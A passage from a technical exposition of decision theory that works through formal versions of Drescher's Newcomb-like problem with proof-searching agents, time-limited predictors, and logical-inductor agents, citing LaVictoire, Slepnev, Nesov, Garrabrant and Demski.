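6. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent relies on a general proof that the predictor will be right. It never works out separately what is in the box, because the predictor searches through proofs, including ones long enough to trace the agent's whole run, and the agent cannot carry out that search within its own limit.

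### An agent with a longer search than its predictor

LaVictoire's second version swaps the two methods. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The payoffs are the same, the agent still works from the highest payoff down, and the predictor still leaves the opaque box empty if it finds no proof.

The agent needs a halting oracle here. Before it moves from one payoff to the next, it has to know that no proof of the higher payoff exists, and no finite search through infinitely many proofs can show this. The predictor in the first version could also search without limit, but it needed no oracle because the agent's run was finite. PA was therefore certain to contain a proof of the agent's choice, and the predictor would eventually find it.

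The predictor's program is now the one with a short, provable limit on its running time, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor can then establish the agent's choice by considering two cases, a full box and an empty one.

1. Suppose that the box is full. PA proves this by tracing the predictor's run, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent's first search finds a proof of that payoff. The proof cannot be about one-boxing, because one-boxing would bring only $1,000,000 and PA is sound. The agent two-boxes.
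2. Suppose that the box is empty. PA proves this too, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The searches for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 fail, since neither action can bring such a sum. In the search for $1,000, the agent finds the proof about two-boxing. A proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000 would be false, because one-boxing now brings nothing. The agent again two-boxes.
3. The agent two-boxes in either case. This whole argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof of two-boxing within its limit and leaves the box empty.

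The agent receives $1,000. This is a formal version of Drescher's problem, and the proof confirms that his story is consistent. A program that one-boxed without searching for proofs would have received $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because ZFC has a short proof that such a program one-boxes.

Playing chicken would not help the agent, because its theory never proves that it will not one-box, so the rule would never apply. The theorem that one-boxing leads to $0 is not spurious either. It follows from the box being empty, which PA proves by tracing the predictor's run. The agent also meets the standard Slepnev set for his halting-oracle agent, to take whichever action its theory proves to be best.

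### Unlimited searches on both sides

In both versions one party stops after N symbols, but the results may not depend on this limit. LaVictoire also described a version with no limit on either party, and credited the idea to Jessica Taylor, another researcher working on these agents. One party has an ordinary halting oracle, so it can learn whether ZFC proves any given statement. The other has a second-level oracle, which answers questions that an ordinary halting oracle cannot.

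The second-level oracle reports what follows from PA+Π₁, the theory that adds every true Π₁ statement to PA as an axiom. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one that a computer can carry out in finite time. One example is "this program never stops", which means that the program is still running after every number of steps. Another is the consistency of PA, which means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No program can list the axioms of PA+Π₁, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

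A version of the lemma still holds. For any statement built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ proves the statement if and only if it is true. The direction from provability to truth again uses soundness, since ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ proves nothing false. For the other direction, each true Π₁ statement is an axiom of PA+Π₁. If a Π₁ statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by calculation.

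The lemma covers the choices of any party with the ordinary oracle, because such a party's choice depends on finitely many questions about whether ZFC proves something, and "ZFC does not prove this" is a Π₁ statement. The results are therefore the same as before. If the agent has the ordinary oracle for ZFC and the predictor has the second-level oracle, the agent one-boxes and the box is full. If they swap oracles, the agent two-boxes and the box is empty.

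These agents are usually written in provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that", and are then called modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate Slepnev's oracle agent into this notation. Another version needs no oracle and puts a finite limit on each search, with one limit much larger than the other.

### Slepnev's program and the missing proof

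Slepnev had already formalised the problem when he posted it in 2011. In his version, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, and the agent can search far enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation. The predictor cannot run the agent's longer search, but it has one extra axiom, that the agent's theory is consistent, which lets the predictor reason about what the agent will do.

The predictor reasons by the same two cases as before, which works only if the agent's theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory would prove every payoff for every action, and the predictor could not tell which proof the agent would act on. The extra axiom rules out inconsistency, so the predictor concludes that the agent will two-box. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0.

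One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than some limit would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that the agent can prove this but has no way to act on it. The agent loses because its decision rule requires it to use the long proof once it has found it, and not because finding the proof does any harm by itself.

Another reader objected that Slepnev had not specified what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. This can happen because the predictor may be unable to prove what the agent will do without the extra axiom. One suggestion, which is also LaVictoire's rule, was that the predictor should then leave the opaque box empty. Under this rule, the agent works out that the box is empty, two-boxes, and receives the same $1,000.

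A related suggestion was for the predictor to search only for a proof of one-boxing, and fill the box if and only if it finds one. Certain programs use a similar rule to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The reply was that the UDT agent would still two-box, and that such cooperation would require the agent to limit its own search in the same way. LaVictoire's second derivation supports this reply. The agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty, so a sound predictor never finds a proof of one-boxing.

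The rule matters more for an agent that does whatever the predictor predicts. Either prediction about such an agent would come true, so the result could depend on details of the predictor's search, such as which proof it finds first.

### Is the agent right to distrust the predictor?

Perhaps the agent is right to two-box. In Slepnev's version and in LaVictoire's second version, the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor's axioms may contradict one another, and its verdict may be worthless. The agent has no obvious reason to one-box if it has no reason to believe that the predictor is accurate.

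In the discussion of this reply, one of LaVictoire's readers still found the agent's theorems worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the agent's theory could not determine the payoff from one-boxing, one might expect the agent to prove nothing about that payoff, or to prove both amounts by spurious reasoning. The agent is acting on a definite, unfavourable conclusion about one-boxing, not on uncertainty about the predictor.

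The two parties' theories also cannot both be consistent if each has an axiom stating that the other is consistent. Suppose they have these axioms. If the first theory were inconsistent, the second could prove this, contradicting its own axiom, so the second would be inconsistent too. The first theory can prove this implication. Since it has an axiom that the second is consistent, it can therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that.

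Giving the agent the stronger axioms would not solve the problem if it kept its longer search. Suppose the agent can search all ZFC proofs and the predictor can search only PA proofs of limited length. The agent can now prove that PA is sound. It can also still prove what is in the box by tracing the predictor's run, so it two-boxes whether the box is full or empty. The predictor therefore finds no proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty.

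The agent's success also depends less on stronger axioms than LaVictoire's first version suggests. In that version, the agent needed ZFC only to show that the predictor would not find a proof of two-boxing first. Suppose instead that the predictor looks only for a proof of one-boxing. An agent that searches PA proofs of limited length can then succeed even if the predictor searches all ZFC proofs. PA proves that if the agent one-boxes, there is a proof that it does, because the agent's run is finite. ZFC proves everything that PA proves, so the predictor will find such a proof and fill the box. The agent therefore has a short proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.

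With a predictor of this kind, and sound theories on both sides, the results are as follows.

| | Agent has the weaker axioms | Agent has the stronger axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor can trace the agent's run | One-boxes, receives $1,000,000 | One-boxes, receives $1,000,000 |
| Agent can trace the predictor's run | Two-boxes, receives $1,000 | Two-boxes, receives $1,000 |

In these cases the agent's payoff depends on computing power, not proof strength, so distrust of the predictor's axioms cannot be the main reason for the loss. Those axioms determine whether the predictor leaves the box empty because it has proved that the agent will two-box or because it has proved nothing.

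### When stronger axioms fail to predict

A predictor with stronger axioms than the agent may still fail to predict what the agent does. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to the claim that PA+100 can predict any agent that reasons with only the first few theories in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. PA+1 is PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+100 is the result of a hundred such additions.

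This agent is a version of modal UDT that moves to the next theory in the series each time a proof search fails. Ordinary modal UDT uses the same theory throughout, so in later searches it cannot assume that the theory used in earlier ones is consistent. The escalating version can assume this, so it can prove that its earlier searches failed.

LaVictoire conjectured that, in simple worlds, a predictor further along the series than any theory the agent uses would always predict the agent correctly. He also conjectured that the agent would choose the action that is best if the predictor is right. Two small worlds refute both claims. In each, the agent chooses between actions α and β, and the predictor is a search for a PA+100 proof that the agent takes β.

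| What happens | Payoff in the first world | Payoff in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes α, and PA+100 proves that it takes β | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes α, and PA+100 does not prove that it takes β | 0 | 10 |
| Agent takes β | 5 | 5 |

In the first world, the agent starts by looking for a PA proof that α pays 10. If it found one, it would take α. But α pays 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, which would then be false. Since PA+100 is sound, there is no PA proof that α pays 10. The agent also cannot prove that β pays 10 or that α pays 5. It then proves that β pays 5, and takes β.

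PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes β, because it would have to prove its own consistency to do so, which it cannot do. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the agent takes β. PA could verify this from the contradiction and would then prove that α pays 10. The agent would find that proof in its first search and take α.

The agent loses nothing in the first world, since β yields 5 and α would have yielded 0. In the second world, the predictor is right and the agent chooses badly. To prove that α yields 10, the agent must prove that if it takes α, PA+100 does not prove that it takes β. This requires proving that PA+100 is consistent, which is impossible in the agent's first theory, PA. The search fails, and the agent eventually takes β and receives 5. A program that always takes α receives 10, because PA+100 never proves that this program takes β.

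Using ZFC as the predictor in the first world would not remove the difficulty, because ZFC cannot prove its own consistency either and the same argument would apply. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests PA+Π₁ instead. The agent's choice depends on whether a few proof searches succeed, and PA+Π₁ settles every such question because its axioms include every true statement that a search never succeeds. A predictor using this theory can therefore foresee the choice, but no ordinary computer could run such a predictor.

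## Predictors that run out of time

In March 2012 Slepnev described a predictor that runs the agent's program instead of reasoning about it. The predictor cannot wait forever, so it stops after N steps. If the agent has not returned an answer by then, the predictor assumes two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Slepnev, who gave Wei Dai much of the credit, called this the limited predictor problem. The agent's payoff now depends on how long it takes to decide as well as on what it chooses.

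| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The step limit stops the endless regress that would defeat Drescher's predictor if it ran the agent step by step. An agent that begins by simulating the predictor has to work through N steps of its own program. This takes the agent more than N steps, so the predictor stops simulating it before it finishes, and the agent loses the million. In Drescher's problem, the agent would lose however quickly it computed the prediction, because it treats the result as settled.

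A program that immediately returns "one-box" wins, but it would fail if someone swapped the labels on the two actions. Slepnev wanted one general agent that could read the description of a world and work out what to do in it, including when the world contained a differently formatted copy of the agent's code.

### An agent with instant answers

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the problem if N is large enough. It uses its oracle to check what its formal theory can prove, first for the chicken rule and then for each action's payoff. The predictor here can run the agent's code step by step, including the oracle calls.

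Each call returns at once, however long an ordinary search for the same proof would take. With two actions and four possible payoffs, the agent needs at most ten answers: two for the chicken rule and eight to match payoffs to actions. The theory can therefore prove an upper limit on the agent's running time. If that limit is below N, the theory also proves that the predictor's simulation will finish and give the right answer. One-boxing then provably leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the world program's code was enough to prove these payoffs, but here the proof must also use the agent's code to show that the agent stops in time.

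The theory can't prove what is in the box. A proof that the box is full would show that the agent does not two-box, and the chicken rule would then make it two-box. A proof that the box is empty would show that the agent does not one-box, since it is known to finish in time, and the rule would then make it one-box. A sound theory therefore proves neither. In LaVictoire's second version of Drescher's problem, however, PA could prove what was in the box, because the predictor's run was an ordinary finite computation.

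### Time limits with no short description

No real computer has a halting oracle, so Slepnev turned to agents that search for proofs themselves by trying every string in order of length. He found that for most values of N, however large, this search takes too long. He had expected to write a program that would succeed for every N above some bound, with the bound allowing for the time any agent needs to read the problem.

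Most large numbers are algorithmically random, which means that no program much shorter than the number can print it. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. So programs more than ten bits shorter than these strings can print fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Suppose that N has 1,000 random binary digits. It is then less than 2^1000, or about 10^301. The agent's search goes as follows.

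1. The predictor has to know when to stop, so its code must define N. Because N is random, this takes about 1,000 bits.
2. A proof about the agent's payoff has to state which world program it is about. It therefore quotes the predictor's code, including N, and is more than 1,000 bits long.
3. The agent tries shorter strings first. There are 2^1000 − 1 strings of fewer than 1,000 bits, which is at least N, and checking each one takes at least one step.
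4. The agent has therefore used up N steps before it reaches any string long enough to be the proof it needs. The predictor has stopped, the box is empty, and the agent gets at most $1,000.

In practice the search is far longer, because the rest of the world program and the reasoning in the proof also take up space. If they add 500 bits, the search takes about 2^500 times as long as the predictor allows. A larger random N does not help, because each extra digit roughly doubles the time limit but also doubles the number of strings to check.

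Slepnev's argument applies only to agents that search blindly for proofs. The reasoning the agent needs is not especially long, and reading the 1,000 digits of N takes far fewer than N steps. The agent spends its time trying wrong strings before it reaches the right one. The argument leaves open whether a computable agent with a better way of finding proofs could solve the random cases too.

### Holding off one's own predictions

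If N is enormous but has a short definition, a proof can quote the world program without becoming long, so an agent that searches for proofs might find one. Slepnev's agent for this case needs some protection against spurious proofs. The oracle agent gets this from the chicken rule, while this agent uses a technique that Nesov (2012) had described earlier that month in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*.

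Nesov started from the halting problem. If some program could predict whether any other program would stop, an agent could run that predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, so no such universal predictor exists. An agent can do the same to any predictor it can simulate, as Scriven's chooser does, and even to its own reasoning. In that case it applies the chicken rule to whatever its proof search finds within a fixed number of steps, which requires no oracle.

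The time limit must be long enough to cover the proofs that could mislead the agent. Suppose the straightforward proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 has length L, and the search also finds a proof of similar length that one-boxing leads to $0. As with the oracle agent, the two proofs together would trigger the chicken rule. The combined proof is only slightly longer than 2L, so if the protected search extends that far, a sound theory never produces the $0 proof in time to affect the choice.

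The programmer needs to know L in advance to set the time limit. One reader pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and raise L too. The programmer therefore needs a value of L that is still an upper bound after the limit is raised. Finding one is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the straightforward proofs do not mention the agent's code, but may not be possible for every agent.

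The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* works out how far to search from the proofs that it finds.

1. It searches for proofs of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" until it has a payoff for every action.
2. It sets L to the length of the longest proof it has found. It then searches all proofs shorter than f(L) = 10^L for one showing that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
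3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

Suppose a world gives utility 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and the agent first finds a spurious proof that action 2 gives 0. The proof has to include the world program, so L is probably greater than that program's length. If L is 200 symbols, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^200 symbols, which is more than enough to include the simple proof that action 2 gives 10. The two proofs together would trigger the chicken rule in step 2, so if the agent's theory is sound, the spurious proof cannot have come first.

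Setting f(L) to L + 1 would probably work in practice, but a faster-growing f makes the agent's behaviour easier to prove. It also gives the agent a better reason to trust the proof it accepted, because the second search ensures that any rival proof is exponentially longer. If a rival were only ten symbols longer, there would be little reason to regard the shorter proof as more natural.

The agent can still fail if a spurious proof is so short that the correct one is longer than even 10^L. Slepnev had not found a world where this happens, but he thought someone could probably construct one.

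### Reasoning about one's own running time

In the limited predictor problem, the payoff is $1,000,000 only if the agent one-boxes and finishes within N steps. To prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000", the agent would have to prove how long it will run. But its running time depends on when it finds the proofs it is looking for, including this one.

Slepnev's solution was to include the running time in the "if" clause. The agent searches for proofs of statements such as

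`if A() = 1 and A stops within g(L) steps, then U() = 1,000,000`

Here L is again a proof length, and g(L) is an upper limit on the whole program's running time if it finds the proofs it needs by length L. The agent need not predict when its search will succeed. If g(L) is less than N, the statement follows from the predictor's code, because an agent that one-boxes within g(L) steps also one-boxes within N steps, so the predictor sees the answer and fills the box. Likewise, two-boxing within g(L) steps leads to $1,000. Once the agent has both proofs, it finishes checking for spurious proofs and one-boxes. It does so within g(L) steps, so both conditions in the "if" clause are true.

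One reader doubted that the explicit condition was necessary, since any proof about the payoff would have to account for the running time anyway. Slepnev conceded that an agent without the condition might find a suitable proof, but questioned whether the proof would be short enough to find in time. After trying to construct one, the reader agreed that it was not obviously short.

The function g grows very quickly because the check for spurious proofs covers every string up to length f(L) = 10^L. If the strings are made of bits, there are roughly 2^(10^L) of them, so the running time is doubly exponential in L. The agent is certain to succeed only if N is larger than that running time.

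For example, suppose that the proofs the agent needs are up to 10,000 bits long. The check then covers proofs of up to 10^10,000 bits, and the agent needs more than 2^(10^10,000) steps. A predictor whose time limit is

`N = 10^(10^(10^6))`

allows far more time than this, yet the definition of N takes up only one short line. The agent finishes in time and gets the million. With the random 1,000-digit limit, the same check would take vastly longer than the predictor would wait. No physical computer could carry out either run, so the result shows what is possible in principle and does not offer a practical way to choose.

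### Choosing how long to run

Slepnev drew a more general idea from this agent. UDT was designed for decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent's program returns. The agent works out what would follow from each possible output, then returns one of them. But a program's operation also determines other facts about it, such as its running time and memory use. A program can contain a description of its own code and count its steps, so it can work out how the payoff depends on both its output and its running time, choose the best combination, and then return that output after running for that long.

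In some worlds this would mean wasting time. If a world paid $1,000,000 only to a program that ran for an even number of steps, a program about to finish after 5,003 steps should take one more. Slepnev's agent cannot do this. It is meant for a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on the output and the running time, and returning the same output earlier never hurts. The limited predictor problem belongs to this class. So does every decision-determined problem, because running time does not affect the payoff there. The agent therefore still one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

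Drescher's problem falls outside this class. His predictor must predict the choice by general reasoning, and some ways of reaching a choice are easier to predict than others. Two programs could both one-box after the same number of steps, yet the predictor might be able to predict only one of them. The payoff then depends on how the agent reasons, which raises the question of whether the problem is fair.

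### Deciding before the prediction is known

Nesov thought that the diagonal method might still help with Drescher's problem. He assumed that the predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and that it predicts two-boxing if it finds no proof. If the predictor is sound, its predictions of one-boxing are always correct. The agent two-boxes if, within the first M steps of its reasoning, it concludes that the predictor predicts one-boxing. Two-boxing would then make the prediction wrong, which cannot happen, so the agent never reaches that conclusion within M steps.

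The rule prevents the agent from learning too early that the box is full, but the agent can still prove that the box will be full *if* it one-boxes. Nesov saw the same distinction in the prisoner's dilemma. A player has a reason to cooperate if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", but if it can prove outright what it will do itself, it risks finding spurious proofs about its other option.

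Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply expect the agent to two-box, given the agent's rule. Another reader objected that if the predictor expected one-boxing, the agent could prove this by tracing the predictor's run, and a rule about what to do with the result would not stop it from finding the proof. Nesov replied that the agent chooses before it gets that far, because it finds the proof about what follows from one-boxing early and acts on it. M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take, so the agent leaves most of its computing power unused. The predictor may then be able to foresee the result of the agent's short run.

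This is close to LaVictoire's first version, in which the agent's limited search let the predictor trace its whole run. Nesov offered his proposal only as a possibility and did not prove that the predictor would succeed. M must give the agent enough time to find the useful proof but not enough to compute the prediction, and Nesov gave no general way to choose M. If the predictor checks the agent by running it, the difficulty with random time limits also returns, because even finding the useful proof may take more steps than the predictor can run.

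## Uncertainty about what a computation will return

Nesov's agent protects itself by acting before it has computed the prediction. A logically updateless agent would not need to act early. It could finish the simulation, learn what is in the box, and still one-box, because that policy looked best when it was uncertain about the prediction.

UDT sets aside its observations by going back to its prior. This does not help with mathematics, because a prior that obeys the laws of probability already gives the predictor's actual output a probability of 1. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, add that assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent, as Drescher's predictor does. Several authors have proposed requiring the agent's probabilities to respect a logical connection between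 two statements only once the agent has proved it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that this leaves open what probabilities the agent should hold before then.

An agent that has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi might reasonably buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can then make a certain profit by buying if it is a 7 and selling if it is not. Under the classical argument for the laws of probability, anyone open to a certain loss is irrational. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, only a logically omniscient agent is safe from such losses, because the bookmaker needs to know just one logical fact that the agent does not. Once the agent computes the digit, its own price moves to $0 or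 $1. The calculation changes its beliefs just as an observation would, although it has observed nothing new.

The agent cannot refuse all such changes, because it has to think to compare policies. It must use some results of its thinking and set others aside. The choice is easy with a coin toss, because the agent sets aside what it saw and keeps what it worked out. But in Drescher's problem, the agent reasons about one program and learns both a useful fact, that the predictor responds to its policy, and a harmful one, that the box is empty.

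### A market in mathematical sentences

Describing this kind of agent requires an account of reasonable beliefs about unfinished computations. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such beliefs as market prices and require only that no trader with limited computing power can profit from them forever. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called a logical inductor, and it works in numbered stages, called days.

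1. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
2. On day n the inductor gives each sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. P_n is the list of prices for day n.
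3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, and the time it takes on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy can respond to all prices up to and including that day's.
4. The value of a trader's cash and shares depends on which sentences are true. Each day, one calculates it for every assignment of "true" and "false" that agrees with the published list and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not".
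5. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Its possible losses are then bounded while its possible gains are not.
6. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits them.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, and the criterion rules out prices that allow this.

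A trader can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one holding must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader would exploit it. In this way, many traders who each notice one inconsistency can force the prices towards consistency.

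Traders' orders must also change gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price above. With the rule, there is always a price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. An agent that consults the market about its own choice needs this rule because its choice depends on the prices of sentences about that choice.

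Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their algorithm gives each trader a budget and combines more and more traders into one large trader. Every day, it looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

### What the prices eventually get right

The criterion guarantees that, in the long run, the price of every sentence settles down, the prices of theorems approach $1, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also become confident in true claims before the theorem prover reaches them. For example, suppose a very slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the claim that it returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write down, but checking it may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor nevertheless learns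 the pattern, and after some point it gives the nth claim a probability close to 1 by day n. For digits of pi that no permitted trader can predict, it learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

None of this implies much about any particular early day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because changing the prices on finitely many days never makes unlimited profit possible. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to a dollar. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence and each margin, such as one cent, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price that fell outside a margin after the day named for it. One of the two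 searches would always succeed, so this would be a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

A logical inductor also does not make decisions, including decisions about which sentences to spend computing time on. An agent that uses one needs its own rule for choosing actions based on the inductor's probabilities.

### The agent at a later stage than its predictor

Demski restated Drescher's problem for logical inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent can compute P_n before it chooses. The predictor has time to compute only P_m, where m is much smaller than n, and fills the box if P_m gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. Each n defines one such problem, m grows with n, and the question is what the agent ends up doing as n increases.

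The predictor can foresee a choice that it could not compute, as Drescher's story requires. If the agent settles into one-boxing, the sentences "the agent at stage n one-boxes" form a pattern of short, provable claims about long computations. A logical inductor learns this kind of pattern early, so P_m comes to assign one-boxing a high probability. It learns a habit of two-boxing in the same way. Demski allows the traders exponential time and writes large numbers compactly, so an early market can trade on sentences about a much later stage. The predictor may be wrong at first, but if the agent settles on one action, the predictor eventually predicts it correctly every time.

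In LaVictoire's versions, the two parties differed in proof strength as well as computing power. Demski argues that for logical inductors these advantages merge into one, because an inductor's stage number measures both how long it has computed and how much it can trust. An inductor whose theorem prover uses only PA still learns to trust ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows from stage to stage, the inductor eventually assigns probability close to 1 to ZFC yielding no contradiction within that limit. This is enough for predicting programs, because if a consistent theory of this strength proves that a program returns a certain answer, and the program does stop, then the answer is correct. Otherwise the theory could also prove the true answer by tracing the run, and would contradict itself. An inductor with enough time can therefore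 use what ZFC proves about programs without having ZFC's axioms.

A logical inductor's price for the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent stays strictly between $0 and $1, even in the limit, because PA cannot settle the statement. The inductor does learn to assign a price near $1 to the claim that PA's proofs up to a given finite length contain no contradiction, and predicting a finite run requires only that.

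The simplest decision rule for such an agent is to take the action with the highest expected payoff under P_n, conditional on taking that action. With the usual payoffs, the agent one-boxes only if P_n(full | one-box) exceeds P_n(full | two-box) by more than 0.001. If m is small enough compared with n, the agent can compute P_m exactly and see whether the predictor fills the box. Then, as long as P_n gives both actions a reasonable probability, the two conditional probabilities are either both close to 1 or both close to 0, for the same reason as with Drescher's original agent. The agent two-boxes, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets $1,000.

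Demski also describes a predictor that has no cutoff and instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box. The agent can again calculate the amount in advance and has no reason to leave the other $1,000 behind, so the amount shrinks as the predictor learns.

### Beliefs about actions that never happen

Each conditional probability in this rule is a ratio of two prices, and it means little when the price of the action is close to zero. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price "full box and one-boxing" at 12 cents and "one-boxing" at 1 cent. The ratio would be 1,200%, but Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 100%.

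The first obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) is that an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take, so nothing corrects its beliefs about them. His example is the choice between $5 and $10 in which proof-searching agents can go wrong. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on two conditional contracts, which are bets that are cancelled if their condition turns out false. The trader bets that taking the $5 pays $5 and that taking the $10 pays nothing.

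The agent relies on these prices and takes the $5. The first contract's price is accurate, and the second contract is cancelled because the agent did not take the $10. The rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders have more accurate estimates but too little money to move the price, and they could not profit from a cancelled bet anyway. The prices therefore satisfy the logical induction criterion even though the agent takes the $5 every time. The false belief persists because the agent acts on it, as happens with a spurious proof.

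One reader asked whether this rich trader was a fair example, and suggested making the market always assign each action at least some small probability. Another replied that this would not be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10. A third approach is to keep the inductor's probabilities consistent with everything already proved, which solves this example because the payoffs are easy to prove. But a logical inductor is meant to guide choices when the agent has no time to find a proof, and the problem remains in those cases.

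### Exploring at random

The obvious remedy is to have the agent occasionally take each action, regardless of what it expects the action to return. This is called epsilon exploration, where ε is the small probability that the agent explores, and it serves the same purpose as the chicken rule for proof-based agents. The agent decides when to explore using a calculation whose result its own market cannot predict. This works in the choice between $5 and $10. Whenever the agent explores by taking the $10, the rich trader's second contract counts and loses money. Eventually the agent takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

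Exploration is dangerous when some action is disastrous, because the agent will eventually take it. Garrabrant considered another problem more serious. An agent that explores may take an action because it looks best or because exploration happened to select it. In the second case, the action surprises everyone who relies on the market, including any predictor no stronger than the agent. The agent therefore learns from exploring what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly.

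Garrabrant illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the agent's own prices, P_n. With the usual boxes, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 times the probability that P_n gives to one-boxing, and exploration makes the agent take its less common action in 1% of rounds.

| The agent's habit | Probability of one-boxing | Opaque box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
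|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually one-boxes | 0.99 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Usually two-boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that usually one-boxes finds that its rare experiments with two-boxing earn $1,000 more, so it switches to usually two-boxing. Its rare experiments with one-boxing then earn $1,000 less, so it keeps the new habit. It now receives about $11,000 a round instead of $990,000. The agent never learns from these experiments that habitual one-boxing earns more, because departing from its habit once does not change what the predictor expected in that round.

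The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally capable player that tries to imitate the agent. Even if both start by cooperating, the agent's random defections are uncorrelated with what the other player expects, so they give the agent a higher payoff than cooperating. The agent learns to defect, and the other player learns to expect it. The predictor in Drescher's problem is less capable than this player and has no better chance of foreseeing when the agent will explore.

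In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski considered making the experiments predictable so that the agent would find out what happens when others expect its action. But if the agent's own market can predict which action it will explore, the other action again has a probability close to zero, and the conditional prices for it become unreliable. The agent therefore needs experiments that the predictor can predict but its own market cannot. This is possible when the predictor is stronger than the market, but in Drescher's problem it is weaker.

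### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even when the predictor is strong enough to foresee every experiment. The agent knows a bit, b, which the predictor considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward, but only if the predictor expects it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. Apart from not knowing b, the predictor is far more powerful than the agent, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if fed a false value of b.

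If the reward is 100, the two policies that matter compare as follows.

| Policy | If b is 0 | If b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 if b is 0, the 10 if b is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that acts on its current prices always takes the 10. When b is 0, the agent cannot get the reward, and 10 is more than 5. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, and its present choice does not affect that. Exploration cannot help, because the agent's experiments correctly show in each case that taking the 10 yields more.

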